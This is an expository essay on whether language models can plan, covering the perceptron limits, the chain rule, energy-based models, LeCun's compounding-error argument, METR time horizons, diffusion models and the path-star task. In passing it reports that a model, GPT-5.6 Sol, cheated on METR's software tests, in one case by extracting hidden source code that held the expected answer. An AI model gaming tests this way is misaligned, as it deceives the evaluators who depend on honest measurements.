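Exclusive or is the smallest case of parity, the task of determining whether the number of active pixels is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors receives input from every pixel. They also proved that, to determine whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors must cover more and more pixels as the grid grows. If we replace "planning" with "computing parity" in the numbered argument, and let A be the limited reach of the detectors, the claim that is usually left unproved is a theorem.

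The theorem depends on that limit and on the single adjustable output unit. Suppose we add two units between the pixels and the output. Unit a fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and unit b fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. An output unit that fires when a − b > 0.5 then computes exclusive or. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could compute such functions, but they judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". They had no proof of this, but readers often trusted it as much as the theorems.

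In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) describes what he calls the official interpretation of the debate, that it had shown researchers had to abandon neural networks. He attributes this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was then becoming established and seeking legitimacy. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, their supporters' success led to a rewriting of the official history. Papert (1988) remarked that the standard version gave him a role in "a romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale.

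Theorists have since proved limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, and readers can apply these results too broadly in the same way. For example, a proof about a single forward pass doesn't necessarily apply to a model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against connectionism

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) also argued that the design of neural networks limits what the networks can do, but they had no theorem of this kind. They were criticising connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. They began by observing that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Classical theories explain this by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of symbols according to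 rules, much as speakers build sentences out of words.

The argument poses a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks only associate representations that have no internal structure, they cannot explain why the two thoughts go together. If the networks do contain structured symbols and rules, they merely implement a classical system, and connectionists have no alternative theory of the mind.

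Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument depends on the assumption that connectionism does without structured representations. They rejected the numbered argument's claim that a connectionist network can't have such representations, pointing to numerous attempts to build them into neural networks. However, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers to the challenge and observes that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

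Later experiments gave critics of the argument more evidence. Millière and Buckner describe SCAN, a dataset on which a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and then has to handle new combinations. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations than on those in their training data, but many transformers have since achieved good or perfect accuracy, some with modified architectures or additional training data. Lake and Baroni, however, got a standard transformer to generalise systematically by training it on a stream of different artificial tasks. In that case, a change in training was enough to overcome a weakness that many had regarded as inherent in neural networks.

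Millière and Buckner don't conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong. A transformer that succeeds on SCAN might implement a classical symbol system or use some other kind of structure, and its behaviour alone doesn't reveal which. The difference matters greatly for a theory of the mind, but much less for judging what a network can do. A network that implements a classical search algorithm does search, and Fodor and Pylyshyn object to "mere" implementation only because psychologists would learn nothing new about thought from it.

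### Impossible, unlikely to be learned, or absent

The statement that transformers can't plan may mean that no transformer could plan, that training is unlikely to produce one that does, or that a particular model doesn't. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

To show that a type of network cannot perform a task, one has to prove that no setting of its weights would work, as was done for exclusive or. Failures by trained models are not enough, because an untried setting might succeed. A single network of that type that performs the task in full would refute a claim of impossibility. The proof has to specify the type of network, including how many layers it has, how precisely it stores numbers and how many tokens it may write before it answers. It also has to specify the task, and "planning" is too vague, so theorists prove results about narrower tasks, such as determining whether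 two points in a graph are connected. A critic who cites such a result still has to argue that planning requires the narrower task.

A task can also be possible for a network but hard for it to learn. In 1969, researchers could write down weights for exclusive or by hand, as in the example with units a and b, but they had no widely known method for training a network's inner layers. To show that training is unlikely to produce planning, experimenters have to train many networks with different starting weights, sizes and data, and see how often a planning mechanism develops. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* provides evidence of this kind for one search task. Such evidence applies only to the training methods tried, and a new method may succeed where they failed, as Lake and Baroni's did on systematic generalisation.

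A model's failure on a planning task is only weak evidence that it doesn't plan. To show that it doesn't, researchers have to examine that particular model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss the difficulty language models have had counting the letter r in "strawberry". The tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network never receives the individual letters, and its mistake is little evidence about whether it can count. A model might fail a planning task because of a similar problem with how its input represents the task.

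Experimenters can get better evidence by intervening on the network's activations. If they suppress every representation of a later word that they can find, and the model still writes the same earlier words, then those representations were probably not guiding the earlier words. But the experimenters may have missed a representation, and the model may plan in other kinds of text. Even a thorough negative result would apply to only one set of weights, and developers could use the same architecture to train a model that does plan.

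## Producing one token at a time

Two arguments against language models' ability to plan start from the fact that they write one token at a time and cannot take any back. The first is that a model cannot take the future into account if it commits to each token before writing the next. The second, which Yann LeCun made famous, is that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.

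### Committing to the opening before the ending exists

The criticism that language models are short-sighted goes back at least to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4. They asked it, for instance, for a short poem whose last sentence repeats the words of the first in reverse order and is still grammatical. A poet would look for a first sentence that also works backwards, but GPT-4 wrote an ordinary one, so its last sentence was ungrammatical. They blamed next-word prediction, which in their view doesn't let a model plan ahead or revise a draft.

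Researchers still make the same complaint. Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026) write in *Stable-DiffCoder*, a paper on a code-writing model, that token-by-token generation "lacks a mechanism for global planning". Noci and colleagues write that the next-token objective forces a model to commit at every step, which keeps it from exploring several plausible continuations.

Committing to each token doesn't by itself rule out planning, since chess players commit to each move and still plan. It would make a model short-sighted only if the model's probabilities for its next token couldn't depend on what should come after that token, but the basic rules of probability show that they can.

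### What the probability of "an" already contains

The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The rule holds for every distribution over texts, including one in which the writers chose each opening to suit its ending. For example, skilled poets would write a range of poems in answer to Bubeck's request. Sampling one token at a time from the right next-token probabilities would produce the same poems in the same proportions.

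The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a small example. Suppose the right continuation is "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.3 and "a clerk" with probability 0.1. The right probability of "an" as the next token is then the sum over all the ways the sentence could go on:

P(an) = 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.6.

The remaining 0.4 goes to "a". After "an", the noun is certain to be "accountant". After "a", it is "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and "clerk" with probability 0.25. Multiplying along each path recovers the original probabilities: 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.3 for "bookkeeper" and 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1 for "clerk".

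So a model that gives "an" the right probability has taken the possible nouns into account before writing one. A short-sighted model would rely on something else, such as "a" being more common than "an" in English. It would write "a" too often, and therefore "bookkeeper" too often.

How the software picks tokens also matters. Sampling according to the probabilities reproduces the distribution exactly, but always taking the most likely token may miss the most likely text. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for "an accountant", 0.35 for "a bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "a clerk", then "a" would have probability 0.6. The software would pick "a" and continue with "bookkeeper", even though "an accountant" was the most likely phrase. Such greedy choices are short-sighted, but the cause is the picking rule, which engineers can change without changing the network.

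By the same reasoning, GPT-4's failure with the reversible poem shows that it gave too much probability to openings that don't work backwards, but not that any model which writes from left to right must do so.

### A number that exists but may be hard to find

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probability exists, but it does not provide a way for a network to calculate it. In some cases, calculating it amounts to solving the whole problem before writing the first token.

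Noci and colleagues give the example of a 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Based on its row and column alone, the first blank cell could hold a 1 or a 3. But a later blank can only hold a 3, which forces the first to be 1. A model should therefore give "1" a probability of 100% at the first blank. If it splits the probability between 1 and 3, it has not taken the later blank into account.

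In their experiments, an ordinary next-token model solved 78% of the 4×4 puzzles but only 12.5% of the 9×9 ones. Their own model also writes the cells in order, but it first runs several internal steps that it has learned to match to the coming cells. It solved 93.5% of the small puzzles and 35.5% of the large ones. A third model, which got extra filler tokens to compute with but no training to look ahead with them, solved 86% of the small puzzles and 12.5% of the large ones. Since the better model also commits to one cell after another, the order of writing can't fully explain why the ordinary one did badly.

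A starker example is text that states a product of two primes, such as 83 × 97 = 8051. If the factors come first, the writer can get the last number by multiplying. If the text reads "8051 = 83 × 97", the writer has to know a factor of 8051 before writing the 8 of 83. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find a factor on an ordinary computer. Both versions contain the same information, and the chain rule applies to both, but the next-token probabilities are easy to compute when the factors come first and infeasible to compute when the product does.

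A network cannot sum over all continuations one by one for text of normal length, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ continuations of ten tokens. It can take a shortcut when choosing between "a" and "an" before "accountant", because only the first sound of the noun matters. How often such shortcuts exist, and whether training finds them, depend on the task and the network.

### Next-token models and energy-based models

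LeCun and others have long favoured energy-based models, which score a complete answer, so the evaluation of its beginning can take its ending into account. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that autoregressive and energy-based models can represent exactly the same distributions over texts.

Let R be the score that an energy-based model gives to an answer. The probability of the answer is exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all possible answers. Suppose the scores are log 6 for "an accountant", log 3 for "a bookkeeper" and log 1 for "a clerk", and every other answer has probability zero. The exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

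A next-token model needs a score q for each single token instead. Blondel and colleagues obtain it by adding two parts:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y).

Here s is the text so far, y is a possible next token, r is the immediate reward for writing y, and V is the value of everything that could follow. V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over the tokens that could come after y. In the example, r is 0 for both articles. After "an", V is log 6, because only "accountant" can follow. After "a", V is log(3 + 1) = log 4. The probability of "an" is therefore 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6, as before.

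The same equation, the soft Bellman equation, appears in reinforcement learning, where it is used to value an action by the rewards it leads to later. Writing a token is in this sense like taking an action, and if a model's scores for single tokens are right, they already include the value of what comes later.

Converting a next-token model into an energy-based one takes work proportional to the length of the text. Converting exactly in the other direction requires starting from the end and working back through all possible texts, so the work grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues point out that training on examples avoids this explicit conversion. The best possible next-token model of a body of text defines the same distribution as the best possible energy-based model, so a network that reached the minimum of the next-token loss would have the right values of V without anyone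 having computed them.

They checked this using transformers small enough, and texts short enough, that they could sum over every possible text. The next-token model and the energy-based model reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The proof assumes that the model can represent any function, as if it stored a separate score for every possible context. A real network has limited size, and its training may stop well short of the minimum loss. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the scores q must both rate the next token and estimate the value of all possible futures, using only the preceding tokens. They also bound the effect of imperfect scores. If every score is within ε of the correct one, the model's distribution over texts of up to T tokens differs from the correct distribution by at most 2Tε, measured by the Kullback-Leibler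 divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to length. It also doesn't establish how small ε is for any real model, and networks may settle on poor shortcuts in training for reasons unrelated to what next-token probabilities can express.

### False first steps

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) starts from the equivalence and asks why trained models still look short-sighted when they write. The paper tests two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on sequences of numbers.

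In one experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a given mean, so the right distribution for the next number was at least approximately known. Across 100 lists with a mean of 10, the first number that Llama wrote averaged −1.9. It averaged 43.7 for a mean of 50, and −9.6 for a mean of 0. Later numbers moved back toward the true mean and settled near it. Yan and colleagues also had the models continue lists that the models themselves had written. Llama's first numbers were then much closer to the true mean in several cases, averaging 9.4 for a mean of 10 and 49.2 for a mean of 50.

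Their explanation is that text a model did not write is slightly unfamiliar to it. The model is uncertain at first about what the prompt requires, so it relies on general expectations from training. As its own output fills the context, the uncertainty shrinks and the model settles on the right interpretation.

The figures support only part of this. The error in the first number is clear for Llama and smaller for Qwen, whose first numbers were significantly off for four of the seven means. But Llama did slightly worse on its own lists when the mean was −30, and for Qwen the difference between the two kinds of list was not statistically significant at any mean. The experiment does show that a trained model's probabilities can be measurably wrong at the first step of a very simple task, an error that the proof by Blondel and colleagues allows for.

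The other experiment looked for plans in the activations. The models listed 60 guesses of people's heights, and Yan and colleagues tried to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier positions. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, which fits other reports that models prepare only a few tokens ahead. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, the predictions improved as the list got longer. Near the end of the list, the activations accounted for almost 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

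Yan and colleagues interpret the improvement as growing commitment to a plan, but it could also come from repetition. They had the models always pick the most likely token, which easily leads to repetitive patterns. Once a list repeats itself, anyone can predict its later entries from the earlier ones, as with the list of even numbers that a model continues by adding two. Some of the fit may also be luck, because each of these regressions had thousands of activation values to fit only 69 sequences, although the method penalises using many values. Yan and colleagues also say they don't know whether models behave the same way when they write ordinary prose.

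### LeCun's compounding errors

The other argument from token-by-token output concedes that each token may be well chosen and asks what happens over hundreds of them. In September 2025, LeCun told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land, a trade site for marketers. His slides let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

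P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so a little over a third of the answers would be correct. For n = 1,000, about one answer in 23,000 would be correct. LeCun adds in his slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and notes that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda does not dispute the algebra, but proposes testing whether real systems, especially those that can check their work, match the formula.

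The share of correct answers depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model has an average error rate of 1% per token over answers of 1,000 tokens. If the errors are independent, a typical answer contains about ten of them, and only 0.004% of answers contain none. If the model instead misunderstands one question in ten, makes 100 errors in that answer, and makes none in the other nine, the average error rate is the same but 90% of the answers are correct.

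Repair matters even more. Following Miranda's suggestion, suppose that an answer is either on track or off track. At each token, an answer that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back on with probability r. If pₙ is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) · pₙ + r · (1 − pₙ).

Starting on track, this works out as

pₙ = r / (r + e) + e / (r + e) · (1 − r − e)ⁿ.

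With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the last term soon vanishes and the probability levels off at 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%. It is the same after 1,000 tokens as after 100. The model still makes nine or ten mistakes in 1,000 tokens, but each lasts only five tokens on average.

Some mistakes can't be repaired by generating more text, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. The bottom row of the table shows what happens if one error in 50 is of this kind and the model recovers from the rest as before.

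| Chance of being on track at the end, with e = 0.01 | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error can be repaired | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Recovery with probability 0.2 per token | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but one error in 50 is fatal | 94% | 79% | 14% |

Exponential decay comes back in the bottom row, only much more slowly, because the rate that now matters is that of fatal errors.

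One could defend LeCun by saying that e always meant the rate of fatal errors, after which nothing the model could still write would make the answer acceptable. If the reader accepts corrections, "17 × 3 = 41, no, 51" contains no fatal error. The formula then no longer needs to assume that errors can't be repaired, but e becomes much harder to estimate. A model that gets one token in 100 wrong may have a fatal error rate far below 1%. The argument would need evidence that this rate is high and can't be reduced.

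The formula applies to anyone who acts in steps, including a climber who has planned the whole route, so it isn't specifically about planning. If anything, a plan makes it easier to recover from mistakes, because someone who knows where they are going can tell when they have strayed.

### What long tasks show

Models might still rarely repair their errors in practice, and some evidence supports LeCun. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that models trained only to continue correct text never learn to handle the errors that build up as they write. They add that reinforcement learning fixes this because the model then trains on its own output.

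*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested execution separately from planning. Models were given the plan and all the facts they needed, and only had to carry out a long series of simple steps, such as keeping a running total. Their accuracy per step still fell over the series, partly because models were more likely to err when their context already contained their own errors. This was true of larger models too. The error rate was therefore neither constant nor independent of earlier steps, and both departures from the formula made accuracy worse than it predicts. Models that wrote out reasoning before each answer were largely unaffected by their earlier errors.

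The philosopher Toby Ord found a pattern much like LeCun's on a larger scale. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he looked at how often agents completed software and research tasks of different lengths. The data fitted a simple model well, in which the agent runs a constant risk of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord suggested that this happens because longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other collections of tasks.

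If Ord is right, a given agent's success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, but it doesn't follow that producing one token at a time fixes the rate of decay. His data came from METR, a Berkeley research group that estimates how long a task AI models can handle. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure is a constant h per minute, the horizon is ln 2 / h, so halving the risk doubles the horizon.

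*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew by a factor of 1,440 across these models, all of which write one token at a time. On Ord's model, the risk of failure per minute of work fell by the same factor.

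Suppose that an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 12-hour task. If it could not correct any errors, a 50% success rate would require e to be about 0.000007, or seven errors per million tokens. Agents probably make more errors than this and correct most of them. Coding agents, for example, often run their programs, read the error messages and change the code.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Lee notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, depends heavily on how one counts its attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives possible values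 from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, and adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new results in November and warned that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

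This unevenness would make sense if long tasks depend on repairing mistakes, because an agent can only repair the mistakes it notices. A crash is easy to notice, but a badly chosen research question may look fine for months. Another explanation is that models get more practice at writing code than at exercising judgment, because developers can automatically reward code that passes its tests but have no such signal for good judgment.

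Results from everyday work are also less impressive than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's published data on its internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The essay attributes this difference to the choice of tasks, since benchmarks favour work that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

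All this counts against the claim that the problem is unfixable, but not against the worry that errors accumulate. Models that use written reasoning, training on their own output, and tools that report errors still produce one token at a time, which was supposed to be the source of the problem. LeCun might reply that these additions already amount to a major redesign, but his own proposal goes further and calls for systems that learn their world model from sensory data such as video.

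### Text written out of order

If writing from left to right makes planning harder, models that write in some other order should plan better. Text-diffusion models allow a comparison. The most common kind starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, using the text on both sides of each blank. It is trained on texts with some of the tokens hidden, which it learns to restore.

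Diffusion models have done well on puzzles. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), Ye and colleagues trained diffusion models and left-to-right models on the same tasks. The diffusion model solved every Sudoku puzzle, while the left-to-right model solved 20.7%. In Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, the diffusion model scored 91.5% and the left-to-right model 45.8%.

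Kim and colleagues showed in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) how much of the advantage on Sudoku comes from the freedom to choose an order. A trained diffusion model solved fewer than 7% of the puzzles when it filled in the cells in random order. The same model, with unchanged weights, solved about 90% when it always chose a cell it was fairly certain about. People solve Sudoku the same way, starting with the cells that have only one possible value, so no single step requires much foresight. A model that writes left to right has to fill in the top row first, however hard it is.

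The order of output thus affects performance, though not quite for the reason that the argument from commitment gives. The diffusion model also commits to its cells, but it does better because it can fill in the easy ones first, which makes the hard ones easier. Likewise, the multiplication is simple for a writer who can put the factors before the product. A good order reduces the need to look ahead, but the results don't show that a model free to choose its order is better at looking ahead when it has to. Diffusion models also use more computation per answer because they pass over the text several times, and the model of Noci and colleagues improved on Sudoku through extra internal steps while keeping the usual order.

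Computer code is a harder test than puzzles and closer to what people use language models for. Fan and colleagues report that most diffusion models for code still lag behind strong left-to-right ones, even though diffusion models can write out of order, as programmers often do when they go back to change an earlier line or write the outline before the details. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because the models often also differed in their data and design. For Stable-DiffCoder, Fan and colleagues took a left-to-right model, Seed-Coder, from a late stage of its training and continued training it with diffusion, using the same architecture and data. Stable-DiffCoder scored higher than Seed-Coder on nearly all of the code benchmarks they tried.

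Some details of the experiment weaken its link with planning, though. Stable-DiffCoder learned to fill in blocks of only four tokens, with the text to the left of the block intact, so it still generates text nearly from left to right. Fan and colleagues chose small blocks after trying different kinds of training on a smaller model. With the same amount of computation, that model did best when it learned new material from left to right before switching to diffusion, and worst when it learned the material by diffusion in both directions from the start.

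They explain this with a line of sums. A model can learn to add from "a = 1, b = 2, a + b = 3" if only the 3 is hidden. But if the line continues with "a = 3, b = 4, a + b = 7" and training hides everything between "b = 2" and the final "a + b =", the model sees a = 1 and b = 2 and has to answer 7, so it learns a false rule. Hiding tokens at random produces many such cases, whereas a model that reads from left to right can usually see the relevant evidence.

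Fan and colleagues attribute the gains to training on the same code with different parts hidden, which lets the model learn more from each example. They don't cite better planning as a cause, although they mention global planning when they introduce the alternatives to left-to-right models.

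## Training on the next token

The arguments about writing in order depend on the assumption that a model has learned good next-token probabilities. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token training can fail to produce accurate probabilities on tasks that require looking ahead, even if the network could represent them. They treat compounding errors as a separate problem because those arise only once the model is writing.

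The chain rule doesn't answer this argument, because it says nothing about what training finds.

### A graph with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle, the path-star task, to be as simple as possible while still requiring a look ahead. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with one-way connections between them, called edges. In a path-star graph, several arms lead outwards from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives the edges, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Here is a graph with five arms:

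- 50 → 12 → 83 → 31 → 7
- 50 → 64 → 9 → 27 → 45
- 50 → 38 → 71 → 16 → 92
- 50 → 5 → 60 → 88 → 23
- 50 → 77 → 34 → 2 → 59

If the goal is 92, the answer is 50, 38, 71, 16, 92. The model's input lists the twenty edges, such as "16 92", "50 5" and "9 27", in random order rather than arm by arm, and every graph has different numbers.

The easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from the goal, because there is never a choice to make. The only edge into 92 comes from 16, and the only edge into 16 comes from 71. One more step back gives 38, which is next to the start.

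In next-token training, however, the network sees the true earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Leaving aside the start node, its loss on this example is

−log p(38 | 50) − log p(71 | 50, 38) − log p(16 | 50, 38, 71) − log p(92 | 50, 38, 71, 16),

where every probability also depends on the edge list and the goal. The network can make the last three terms tiny by a simple rule, which is to find the edge that begins with the latest node and copy its other end. That turns 38 into 71, 71 into 16 and 16 into 92, without any use of the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

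The rule doesn't help with the first term, because five edges leave 50. A network that gives each neighbour a probability of 1/5 has a loss of log 5, or about 1.61, on that term. To do better on new graphs, it has to work back from the goal internally, which takes three lookups in a row. The only feedback it gets is whether 38 was right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue informally that this feedback is close to all-or-nothing. If one lookup is wrong, the network ends up at an unrelated node, and the answer is no better than if all three were wrong. If there are ten candidate operations for each lookup, training has to find the right combination out of 1,000, with no sign of progress when two of the three are correct. Nodes 16 and 71, the intermediate results of working backwards, could have provided such signs. But once the network can copy them, predicting them no longer teaches it anything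 about the goal.

The network can still reduce the first term on its training graphs by memorising the answers. On a new graph it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it is right one time in five.

### What failed and what repaired it

The experiments used GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a transformer already trained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent network trained from scratch. Each learned from 200,000 graphs and then had to solve new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for five arms of the length shown above:

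| Model | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |

Ordinary training gave about 50% accuracy with two arms and about 10% with ten. To check that the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first node. On five-armed graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, even when it did not lead to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level performance on path-star graphs of various sizes.

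When the answer runs from the goal to the start, each node can be worked out from the one before, and all three models learn the task. This shows that learning the task depends heavily on the order of the training text. But the reversed answer spreads the lookups over several tokens, so the result doesn't show that the models could find the first node of the ordinary answer in a single forward pass.

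The last column gives better evidence on that point. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless token, a method they call teacherless training. The network could not copy from those nodes and had to predict the whole path from the graph and the query. GPT-2 Large solved 99% of new graphs, so it must have worked out that 38 was on the correct arm before it wrote anything. It also learned the later nodes sooner than the earlier ones, as expected if it was learning to work backwards.

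GPT-2 Large has the same layers in all three columns, so its 19.4% reflects how it was trained. The other two models couldn't fit their training graphs without the earlier nodes, so it remains unclear whether they could have done the lookups in one pass. Mamba's score under ordinary training does show that the failure isn't limited to transformers.

In a further test, GPT-2 Large trained to predict only the first node reached 18.9% accuracy. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut does harm because it reduces the whole task to this one hard prediction.

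They add that no program wrapped around such a model could recover a plan from it. This seems too strong for five arms. A program that reran the model until the path ended at the goal would usually succeed after a few tries. But the program would then be doing the search, and it would need more tries with more arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later confesses that he is a double agent who had to keep the enemy's trust. Given the betrayal and the confession, what follows is easy to predict, so a model may never learn to plan the betrayal to set up the later twist. They present this as speculation. They did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the failure at all.

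### Frydenlund's reply

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes what the path-star result shows. In its experiments, eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on a constant stream of new graphs still failed under ordinary training, even on graphs of nine nodes. But several small changes made the task learnable, and most of them kept next-token training. Hiding some of the earlier nodes was enough, for example, as was mixing arms of different lengths or letting the query name any node on the right arm instead of always the last.

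The change to the query shows best why this works. The network needs one step back to find 38 if the query contains 71, two steps if it contains 16, and three if it contains 92. The network no longer has to learn three lookups at once, because each question prepares it for a slightly harder one. It learns to choose the first node even though the shortcut still works for all the later ones. Frydenlund concludes that training has to break the task into smaller versions of itself, and that removing the shortcut is unnecessary.

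Frydenlund also argues that planning isn't the hard part. In one set of experiments, models had to begin by writing the first and last node of every arm. This involves no choice between arms, but the models solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could pick out the first nodes and the last nodes but couldn't match them up. They had not learned to follow an arm internally from one end to the other.

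Under the classical definition, this is still a failure of planning, even though there is only one solution. Frydenlund's case about the training objective is stronger, because next-token training fails on one version of the puzzle but changing the examples alone can make it succeed.

However, the repairs were tested only on graphs with at most five arms of 15 nodes, and every method did worse as the graphs grew. Under conditions close to the original ones, with a fixed set of training graphs, letting the query name any node on the arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

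### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead of the data. The network gets extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead, and training minimises the average of

−log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

over all positions t and over m = 1, …, k. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. With k = 2, the network in our example has to predict both 38 and 71 when it has only reached 50, so it can't copy 71 from the edge that begins with 38. Once training is over, the software ignores the extra outputs and the model writes one token at a time as usual.

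Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared the two objectives on graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many graphs they used. When they trained the model to predict one extra token, accuracy reached 100% after half a million graphs. On graphs that fork at every node, where the copying rule doesn't work, ordinary training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The shortcut therefore explains only part of the difference.

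The benefit varied a lot between tasks. In Countdown, the arithmetic game, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% when the network predicted seven tokens at once. On logic puzzles solved by finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Huang and colleagues also analysed mathematically why the ordinary objective fails, using a simplified two-layer transformer and a graph with two arms, each with one node between the start and the end. The transformer can solve this task if layer 1 fetches the goal from the query and layer 2 finds the edge that ends in the goal and reads off where it begins. But ordinary training that starts from weights of zero first makes layer 1 less likely to fetch the goal. This happens because layer 2 is still averaging over all positions, and the correct node appears in the edge list, never at the position where the query names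 the goal. The extra output is trained to predict the goal directly from layer 1's output, so layer 1 learns to fetch the goal, and layer 2 can then learn the rest.

The proof gives a clear example of a network that can represent a solution but doesn't learn it. It is a poor guide to where full-sized transformers fail, because Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to succeed on arms this short, where the answer is the node before the goal. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer that they trained with the multi-token objective on five-armed graphs.

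*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments on stories, several methods of training networks to predict multiple tokens ahead made them markedly worse at predicting the very next token. The paper's own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, avoided this. Developers have still used multi-token prediction to train some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, so arguments about pure next-token training don't apply to every current model, even before reinforcement learning.

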